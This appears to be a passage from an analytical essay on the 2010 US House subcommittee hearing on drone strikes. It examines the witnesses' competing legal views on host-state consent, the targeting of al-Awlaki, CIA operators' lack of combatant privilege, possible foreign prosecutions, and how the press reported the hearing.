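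The analogy is not exact, since police in Arizona can make arrests and gun-running is not an attack like 11 September. Anderson would also distinguish Arizona, as he did London and Paris, from the ungoverned parts of Yemen or Somalia. But he conceded in another footnote that this distinction does not strictly come from international law, which treats states as equals. He based it on comity, the respect that states show to legal systems they consider similar to their own. The difference in protection between Arizona and Yemen therefore depends, on his view, on how the attacking state regards each place.

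### Why consent may not be enough

Anderson and Banks thought a strike could be lawful without the host state's consent. Lewis thought consent was always required, and that if the state gave it, the United States could attack an al-Qaeda member there under the ordinary rules of war. O'Connell also thought consent was necessary, but that it was often not enough.

As with the 2002 strike in Yemen, O'Connell argued that a government cannot authorise force it may not use itself. Without an armed conflict, human rights law limits a government to the force police may use. Her written testimony applied similar reasoning to Somalia. She thought American strikes there had some justification where they helped Ethiopia's intervention, which began in late 2006 with some support from the UN and the African Union. This justification did not cover strikes the United States carried out independently or after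 Ethiopia had left.

The principle is sound, since a government can waive its own complaint about a violation of its territory, but not another person's right to life. Whether the principle makes a strike unlawful depends on the earlier disputes. If Lewis was right that the war with al-Qaeda extended to Yemen, the rules of war would permit the killing, and Yemen's consent would remove the remaining objection, that the strike violated its territory.

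Consent can also be hard to prove. Pakistan's president had protested against some strikes, while its army or intelligence services had reportedly helped with others, and the drones appeared to be based in Pakistan. O'Connell pointed out that Congo had invited Ugandan troops in, but the Court still found Uganda in breach because they stayed after Congo indirectly signalled that they should leave. Pakistan could similarly argue that its protests withdrew any secret permission.

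Flake removed these doubts by supposing that Yemen had approved a strike on the "underwear bomber", Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on 25 December 2009. O'Connell answered that police rules still applied. Those rules would let an officer shoot a bomber who was about to detonate a device, without warning if a warning would lead to deaths. They would not allow a missile strike on a training camp weeks earlier, when the authorities could still try to arrest him or keep him off the plane. Those alternatives make her answer more reasonable than it sounded, though they would not help much if nobody could reach the camp and the United States did not know which flight he would take.

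### One target in four places

Near the end of the hearing, Tierney asked whether the US military could attack an al-Qaeda member in Afghanistan, and whether it still could if he moved to Pakistan and then Yemen. He then asked about Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric believed to be hiding in Yemen, whom the administration had reportedly put on its target list. Tierney asked whether it would be lawful to "blow him up" if he went back to Texas.

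| Place | O'Connell | Glazier | Anderson | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Pakistan, with its agreement | Only as part of Pakistan's own armed conflict | He may still be an imminent threat | No objection | No objection |
| Yemen | No | No, unless he is about to attack the United States | Yes, if Yemen is unwilling or unable to control its territory | No answer here; earlier said the law "may permit" strikes in Yemen |
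| Texas (al-Awlaki) | No direct answer; said there was no armed conflict in the United States | No answer | No | No, because an arrest is possible there |

Tierney had specified that the man in Yemen might not be involved in anything imminent, and at first assumed that nobody objected to a strike. O'Connell interrupted to say that it would be unlawful, and that the other three witnesses did not share her view. But Glazier agreed that a strike would be unlawful on these facts, although he relied on the *Caroline* rule and did not accept her geographic limit.

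Banks's reason for sparing al-Awlaki in Texas led Tierney to ask whether an arrest might also be possible abroad. Banks said that if it was, the United States should pursue it. His written testimony had made the same point about American law, which he thought allowed the president to kill an identified terrorist only after exhausting other means of apprehending him. Anderson disagreed, saying there was no obligation to arrest a target even where that was possible, though showing that a strike was necessary should probably include asking whether the authorities in a place like London could act.

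### Al-Awlaki and the killing of citizens

Representative Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked each witness whether the United States could legally target an American citizen. Anderson said yes and stressed reports that al-Awlaki had moved from making statements to helping plan operations. Banks also said yes, citing the president's constitutional powers and the 2001 authorisation. Glazier limited his answer to the law of war, under which he thought a citizen who joined the enemy's forces was a lawful target. He relied again on *Ex parte Quirin*, in which the Supreme Court held that a claim to American citizenship did not protect an enemy combatant.

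O'Connell said that soldiers could kill a citizen who fought them on the battlefield. Anywhere else, the authorities should try to arrest him, and could kill him if he was very dangerous and resisted. "Otherwise, we all have human rights", she told Welch. She would have given a Yemeni the same protection as a citizen.

In his written testimony, Anderson argued that killing a citizen abroad without a trial was not a new idea. He imagined an American scientist defecting during the Cold War with vital nuclear secrets, and a CIA sniper shooting the scientist outside the Soviet embassy in East Berlin. The example shows that a government might feel compelled to kill a citizen outside an armed conflict, but it does little to show that self-defence would make the killing lawful, because the scientist is not about to attack anyone.

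When Tierney asked whether the administration's case against al-Awlaki rested on self-defence or on his being a combatant, Anderson guessed self-defence, then said he did not know. In *The Mary Ellen O'Connell and Benjamin Wittes Debate on Targeted Killing* (Opinio Juris, October 2010), he thought the administration preferred to argue that the armed conflict extended to Yemen because its participants had gone there, or that al-Awlaki's group was fighting alongside al-Qaeda. These arguments fitted the authorisation from Congress better than self-defence did. Anderson still defended the self-defence argument, but thought new information had strengthened the armed-conflict argument.

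An American drone attacked al-Awlaki's truck in Yemen on 30 September 2011 and killed him (*Editor's Note on the Targeted Killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi*). A Justice Department white paper that became public in February 2013 set out conditions for killing an American citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader abroad. One was that capture be infeasible, which Banks would also have required. But a threat could count as imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future, which was close to Anderson's position.

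### The argument since the hearing

Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, completed a study of targeted killing in late May 2010. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he wrote that some states' policies had blurred and expanded the boundaries of the law. The South-North Development Monitor reported his view that, under human rights law, killing can never be the sole objective of a police operation. Alston also recognised that a state may invoke self-defence to justify using force in another state without its consent. Self-defence may excuse the violation of that state's territory, but the killing needs its own justification, whereas Anderson's third category combines the two questions.

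UN experts continued to take this approach. In a 2013 report excerpted by the ICRC, the special rapporteur on counter-terrorism accepted that a list of individual military targets can be lawful in an armed conflict. He wrote that outside armed conflict, human rights law forbids almost any counter-terrorism operation whose sole or main purpose is to kill.

The American debate became more personal. Benjamin Wittes, an editor of the national security law blog Lawfare, announced in *Forthcoming Debate* (2010) that he would debate O'Connell at Fordham Law School on 23 October. O'Connell had written that the CIA's participation in killings was a crime. Wittes asked whether that made Obama, who had ordered the killings, a "serial killer". Two days later he repeated the question in the title of another post, *Is Barack Obama a Serial Killer?* (2010). He complained that she took uncompromising positions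 without discussing what they implied.

By Anderson's account, O'Connell replied that it was politically unrealistic to consider going after Obama or Koh. Foreign Policy Blogs (2010) reported that she wanted the president to bring his policy into line with the law from then on, and thought that Wittes had succeeded in changing the subject. Wittes had a fair point about the word "crime", because a crime needs someone who committed it, but pointing out that her conclusion was unwelcome did not show which step of her argument was wrong.

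More broadly, Anderson thought that lawyers should discuss whether an interpretation of international law was plausible, and be slower to call one side's conduct criminal. Dan Joyner asked in a comment whether the United States would then accept Iran's plausible arguments that it was complying with its nuclear obligations. Anderson's approach does face this problem, and O'Connell had raised much the same one when she discussed Arizona.

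In 2013 the Peshawar High Court in Pakistan, ruling on a March 2011 drone strike that had killed more than 40 people at a tribal meeting in North Waziristan, held that American strikes in the tribal areas violated Pakistan's sovereignty and were war crimes. It ordered the government to take the matter to the UN and to stop the strikes, by force if necessary. Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, had admitted that spring to approving a few strikes, so the ruling supported O'Connell's warning that Pakistan could later disown any secret consent. But the court did not share all of her reasoning, since war crimes can take place only in an armed conflict and she argued that the United States was not in one in Pakistan.

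The "unwilling or unable" doctrine gained support after the United States began attacking Islamic State in Syria in 2014 without the Syrian government's consent. The U.S. government told the Security Council that Syria could not or would not deal with the group, and Turkey, Canada and Australia made similar claims in 2015. Germany and Belgium argued more narrowly that the group held territory over which Syria no longer had effective control. That is close to the situation O'Connell had described in her comments on *Congo v. Uganda*.

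Other states oppose the doctrine. At an informal Security Council meeting that Mexico convened in February 2021, China said that a state may act against a non-state group in another country only with the consent of that country's government. Mexico and Brazil also objected to broad readings of Article 51. Many governments have taken no clear position, which makes it hard to show that the doctrine has become customary law.

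## Who may operate drones, how they may be used, and what the press reported

O'Connell told the subcommittee that only a lawful combatant may kill with a drone, and that the CIA and its civilian contractors "have no right to do so". She would therefore have objected to a CIA strike even if it took place in an armed conflict and Pakistan had asked for it.

In her written statement, O'Connell argued that only members of the armed forces have the combatant's privilege. CIA officers are outside the military chain of command, American military law does not require them to follow the laws of war, and she said they had no training in those laws. She thought the agency's harsh interrogations of prisoners had already shown the danger of this. At the hearing she added that CIA officers wear no uniforms. These reasons resemble the usual tests for prisoner-of-war status, which Small Wars Journal lists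 as command responsibility, distinctive insignia, openly carried weapons and compliance with the laws of war.

O'Connell called the lack of training the most important point, but she had little evidence for it. In a footnote, she cited an email Banks sent her in September 2009. When Foster asked how much legal training drone operators received, she replied, "I quote Bill Banks as saying 'none.'" Banks then told Foster that they had been discussing what was publicly known, that he had since read there might be some training, and that he had no inside information. Glazier did not know either, but he added that American soldiers often learn the rules from pocket cards without realising that this is training in the law of war.

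O'Connell answered that training mattered because the operator makes the final decision. She said military crews would not fire if unknown people were in a house with the target, because they would presume those people were civilians. A CIA officer, she said, would measure success by killing the person on the list. She had interviewed drone operators, but she gave the subcommittee no evidence of how CIA crews decided whether to fire.

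### What follows from lacking the privilege

Glazier and Anderson only partly agreed with O'Connell about the CIA, although she told Tierney that they agreed with her. All three thought that CIA officers could face prosecution abroad, but O'Connell went further and called the CIA's killings "a clear violation of international law".

Glazier did not think that followed. Emptywheel's *Our Unlawful Enemy Combat-Drones and Their Spooky Button-Pushers* (2010) reproduced a passage of his written statement in which he said that people who fight without the privilege "do not violate the law of war by doing so". He and most law-of-war scholars he knew believed that such people simply have no immunity from local law. The country where the missile landed could therefore prosecute a CIA pilot for deaths, injuries or damage.

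Anderson (2010) reached a similar conclusion in a note he added to *Written Testimony Submitted By Kenneth Anderson* after the hearing. CIA officers may take part in an armed conflict as civilians, although doing so makes them lawful targets for an enemy that has the right to fight. He thought the uniform mattered little for someone in an office at CIA headquarters, because the rules exist to stop fighters from hiding among civilians and a pilot at a desk in Virginia is not doing that.

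Anderson wrote that outside an armed conflict, the CIA does not claim the privilege, and its officers almost certainly break local law, as spies do. The American military promises to acknowledge its people even on secret missions and to demand prisoner-of-war status for them, but CIA officers outside an armed conflict get no such promise.

O'Connell had support from at least one specialist. Gary Solis, who wrote a textbook on the law of armed conflict, called the CIA's operators "unlawful combatants", like the fighters they targeted, according to Common Dreams' *Drone Wars and Buffalo Urine* (2010). But under the treaties, a civilian who fights loses protection from attack while doing so. Fighting is not itself a war crime, and any punishment is left to ordinary law. Glazier and Anderson had the better argument on this point, though under their view the CIA's pilots could still face murder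 charges.

O'Connell's contrast between the CIA and the Air Force also has a problem. The treaties grant the privilege in wars between states, but she saw the fighting in Pakistan as an internal conflict that the United States could join only by invitation. In an internal conflict, a foreign soldier's immunity from local courts depends largely on the host government's law or its agreement with his own government. So an Air Force crew would not automatically be safer from prosecution in Pakistan than a CIA crew.

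Lewis (2010), in *Submission of Michael W. Lewis*, proposed solving the problem by making the CIA's drone pilots and strike planners combatants. He cited Article 43(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, which lets a state incorporate a paramilitary or armed law enforcement agency into its armed forces after notifying the other parties to the conflict. The pilots would also need a clear chain of command that enforced the law of war. Officers who flew only surveillance missions would not need to become combatants.

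Lewis did not explain how this would work against al-Qaeda. The article was written for wars between states, the United States had not ratified the treaty, and it is unclear whom Washington would notify. Incorporation would also make the strikes much harder to deny. Anderson thought the main reason for using the CIA in Pakistan was that it gave the Pakistani government a "fig leaf", letting it say that the American military was not fighting there.

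A simpler solution was to have the military carry out the strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Seeking Daylight on U.S. Drone Policy*, an interview with the former State Department lawyer John Bellinger, discussed reports that the White House was considering moving most authority over lethal drones to the Pentagon. The CIA nevertheless kept a role, and in July 2022 it used a drone to kill al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul.

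### The comparison with Guantanamo

Glazier's most damaging point was that the government seemed to apply one rule to its enemies and another to itself. His example was Omar Khadr, a Canadian whom American forces had captured in Afghanistan in 2002, when he was 15. The United States was prosecuting him at Guantanamo Bay on a charge of throwing a grenade at an American soldier. Soldiers are normally lawful targets for their enemies, but the prosecutors argued that killing one is a war crime if the killer lacks the combatant's privilege.

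CIA pilots also lack the privilege. Glazier said that if the theory was right, they were committing war crimes, and so were the officials who directed them. He did not accept the theory himself. "Either we are wrong at Guantanamo", he told the subcommittee, "or we are seriously wrong in using the CIA".

Anderson could reply that terrorist groups have no right to fight at all, while the CIA acts for a state. But that does not explain why fighting without the privilege should be a war crime for Khadr and only a breach of local law for a CIA officer.

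The government had just changed its position. On 27 April 2010, the day before the hearing, Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved a new manual for the military commissions at Guantanamo. Under one of its comments, a commission may convict an unprivileged fighter of murder even if his conduct did not violate the international law of war. The change let the government keep prosecuting Khadr without implying that CIA pilots were war criminals, but it also weakened the claim that Khadr had committed an international crime. None of the witnesses mentioned the manual. Khadr pleaded guilty that October.

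The Justice Department's July 2010 memorandum on al-Awlaki, which a court released in redacted form in 2014, took the same view of the privilege as Glazier. It said that a killing that otherwise complies with the law of war does not violate it just because the killer lacks the privilege. The memorandum also addressed a federal statute that makes it murder for an American to kill another American abroad. It relied on the "public authority" justification, under which an official does not commit a crime by carrying out a lawful government duty, and applied it to both the CIA and the military.

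The Justice Department's later white paper made a similar argument. Opinio Juris' *Why the “Public Authority” Defense Does Not Work for the CIA* (2013) disputed it. Its author had raised the foreign-murder statute in an April 2010 post, which he thought was probably the one The New York Times had linked to the government's deliberations.

The title of Congress's 2001 authorisation refers to the use of the "United States Armed Forces", which gives some basis for treating the CIA differently from the military. Banks cited other authorities for the CIA, including presidential findings, but by law a finding cannot authorise a violation of a federal statute. The government therefore needed to show that the murder statute did not apply. Even if it succeeded, its argument would not bind a foreign court.

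### Could a foreign court try them?

O'Connell cited Italy as evidence that the danger was real, saying twice that 17 CIA agents were under indictment there for kidnapping a man in Milan. Her figure was too low and her account was out of date. Italian prosecutors had charged 26 Americans over the 2003 abduction of the Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, and in November 2009, five months before the hearing, a Milan court had convicted 23 of them in their absence. Almost all were CIA personnel. The case shows that a friendly country may prosecute American officers, but also that it is hard to punish them once they have left.

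She also warned that Pakistan could try CIA personnel for murder if relations worsened. In late 2010 Kareem Khan, a journalist whose son and brother had died in a strike on North Waziristan, began legal action that publicly named the CIA's station chief in Islamabad, who left the country that December. In June 2014 the Islamabad High Court ordered the police to open a criminal case against the station chief and John Rizzo, a former senior CIA lawyer. The police registered a case in 2015 and then transferred it to the authorities responsible for the tribal areas, and neither man was tried.

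O'Connell was therefore right that a Pakistani court might treat the strikes as possible murders. The names of the two suspects, a station chief and a lawyer, were public. An unidentified pilot in Virginia would be much harder to charge, as Raw Story's *CIA drone operators could be prosecuted for war crimes, lawyer tells Congress* (2010) had pointed out soon after the hearing.

Anderson wanted Congress to say that the United States would regard any foreign legal action against its officers as an unfriendly act. At the hearing he said that Spain was already narrowing its law on trying foreigners for crimes committed abroad, and that people he had spoken to there attributed this to fear of losing Chinese contracts, not to American pressure. He concluded that the United States should make countries face stronger consequences for bringing such cases. Glazier had just pointed out that Congress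 could protect CIA officers under American law but could not give them immunity abroad. The pressure Anderson proposed might stop a prosecution, but it would not show that the officer had acted lawfully.

### Who may fire back?

Foster asked whether the Taliban could attack drone operators in Nevada, either in their control bunkers or at home. The question exposed the same confusion between immunity and lawful targets. O'Connell answered no because of her geographic limit, while Glazier answered yes because he believed combatants can be attacked almost anywhere. Glazier's rule would seem to cover both the bunkers and the homes, subject to proportionality.

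Foster then asked whether it mattered more where the missile exploded or where the operator sat. O'Connell said CIA operators in the United States were committing a crime, but that the Taliban's remedy would be to use law enforcement procedures and complain to the American authorities. She admitted that the Taliban were in no position to do so. Glazier thought CIA operators, as civilians directly participating in hostilities, were also open to attack.

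Anderson said he agreed with Glazier, with one qualification that led him to a different answer. He said a terrorist group has no right to take up arms, even if it attacks only soldiers. He compared al-Qaeda to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), whose attacks on British soldiers Britain treated as crimes.

These answers can be reconciled, because Glazier was describing whom the law of war allows a party to attack, while Anderson was describing whom it protects from prosecution. The United States could prosecute a Taliban member who attacked an Air Force pilot in Nevada, because the attacker would have no combatant's privilege, but the pilot would still not be a protected civilian. Similarly, a CIA officer who fires at a Taliban commander may have a lawful target but has no immunity. Anderson's analogy is less convincing for the Taliban, which had governed most of Afghanistan until 2001, than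 for al-Qaeda.

### The Red Cross guidance

Representative Welch asked the witnesses whether they agreed with the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities. Banks objected to its treatment of part-time fighters. He said an American soldier remains a target after going home to watch television, and he thought the guidance made it too hard to target insurgents who went home at the end of the day.

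Anderson accepted most of the guidance but called some provisions "completely over the edge" and said that most of the ICRC's experts had not supported them. O'Connell said that only a few experts had dissented, and that they came from countries that wanted a broad right to use force and from some of those countries' allies. The ICRC issued the guidance as its own view and did not list the experts, so the document does not show who was right.

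O'Connell saw the guidance as a compromise. It allowed attacks on more people but required that killing them be necessary, and it extended this protection to regular soldiers. Glazier thought the higher standard might be a good idea but went beyond what states had accepted as law. If O'Connell was right, a fighter's status alone would not always justify killing him. An army might have to capture him where it could do so safely, even in a combat zone.

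In her written statement, O'Connell applied this requirement to Pakistan. According to the passage she quoted, the requirement becomes more important as a party gains the ability "to control the circumstances and area" of its operations. The United States did not control Waziristan, so the passage supports her argument there less than she suggested. The passage would be more relevant where American or allied forces could safely make an arrest.

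Glazier pointed out that the guidance matters only if the enemy are civilians. By refusing to treat al-Qaeda and the Taliban as combatants, the United States had limited its own right to attack them. He wrote that it could not target their financiers, bookkeepers or propagandists, and that reported plans to target Afghan drug traffickers who funded the Taliban would be "clearly" unlawful. Banks thought Congress should decide whether financial or logistical support should make someone a target. Its decision would bind American forces, but a broader definition would not remove a bookkeeper's protection under international law.

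### Whether the strikes did more harm than good

O'Connell argued that strikes in Pakistan broke the rules of war even when they were part of Pakistan's own battles. She wrote that the strikes were hard to justify as a military necessity because they encouraged people to fight the United States, and that they had a disproportionate impact. At the hearing she also relied on the just war tradition, under which force should do more good than harm.

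She told the subcommittee that "empirical data" showed that major military force was counterproductive against terrorism. On drones, her written statement relied on two quotations. David Kilcullen, a counter-insurgency expert, had told Congress in 2009 that the strikes caused "a feeling of anger that coalesces the population around the extremists", and led to extremism in other parts of Pakistan. The other quotation, from The New York Times, came from an expert whom she did not name, who thought that the campaign's successes defeated its purpose because additional strikes made Pakistanis angrier about civilian harm and the violation of their sovereignty. Both were informed opinions, but neither included data on recruitment or civilian deaths.

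Later research has not produced a clear answer. In 2016 Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found that strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks there. In 2018 Aqil Shah, drawing on interviews with people from North Waziristan, found little evidence that strikes drove recruitment. But in 2023 Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter, who used changes in wind to separate the effects of strikes from other causes, found that strikes increased terrorism in Pakistan as a whole. These results could all be true if strikes disrupted militants locally but provoked attacks elsewhere, which is close to what Kilcullen had described.

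Even clear evidence that the campaign was counterproductive would not prove O'Connell's legal claim. Killing a commander can be militarily necessary even if the wider campaign is a mistake. Proportionality is also judged strike by strike, so a high total of civilian deaths may be a sign that something is wrong, but one cannot tell from it which strikes broke the rule.

Outsiders rarely had the information to judge individual strikes. Anderson said CIA officials believed civilian harm was far lower than reported, and urged the agency to publish what it could and consider sharing its figures privately with the ICRC. Lewis wanted independent investigations after strikes, like those Israel's Supreme Court required when it approved targeted killings in 2006.

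Representative Mike Quigley, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether an independent body, such as the court that approves secret wiretaps, should review killings in advance. Anderson, Banks and O'Connell opposed involving the courts and preferred oversight by Congress. Anderson thought judges lacked the expertise, and O'Connell said that nothing could justify the CIA's killings, "so how could a court help?" Banks wanted Congress to set criteria for strikes outside traditional battlefields, so that overseers would have something to check. He and Peter Raven-Hansen had already argued in 2003 that American law treated targeted killing as a "tightly managed and fully accountable weapon", according to *The Evolution of Law and Policy for CIA Targeted Killing* (2012).

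### How the press reported it

The press was more interested in whether CIA officers could go to prison than in the geographic limits of armed conflict. According to CNN's report, reproduced in the blog post *US House subcommittee has hearings on* (2010), the biggest controversy appeared to be over CIA strikes. CNN quoted O'Connell on the agency's lack of training and the harm done by military force, but left out her main argument, that drones are lawful only in combat zones.

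CNN also reported that, according to Glazier, CIA personnel "could be guilty of war crimes", without explaining that this depended on a Guantanamo theory he rejected. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn repeated the claim without the condition or Glazier's name. Wired's headline said that a "law prof", who was Glazier and not O'Connell, thought drone pilots could be tried for war crimes. Nathan Hodge, who wrote the article, was more cautious and called the risk "at this point theoretical". Outside the Beltway's *Are CIA Drone Pilots Criminals?* correctly reported Glazier's view that the strikes were not war crimes but the pilots could still face ordinary criminal charges.

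The Associated Press was more precise, reporting in *Legal questions raised over CIA drone strikes* that the attacks might put intelligence officers at risk of prosecution for murder in foreign countries. The blog post *Shredding the Constitution Continues* (2010) shows that one newspaper ran the report under the line "Professors say US could be charged", although the witnesses had warned about charges against individuals, not against the United States.

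AFP had already taken this angle on 24 March, the day after the subcommittee's first hearing, when *US drone raids could land CIA officers in court* (2010) led with a warning from Anderson that foreign courts might prosecute CIA officers for war crimes. Anderson supported the strikes and wanted the government to defend the people carrying them out.
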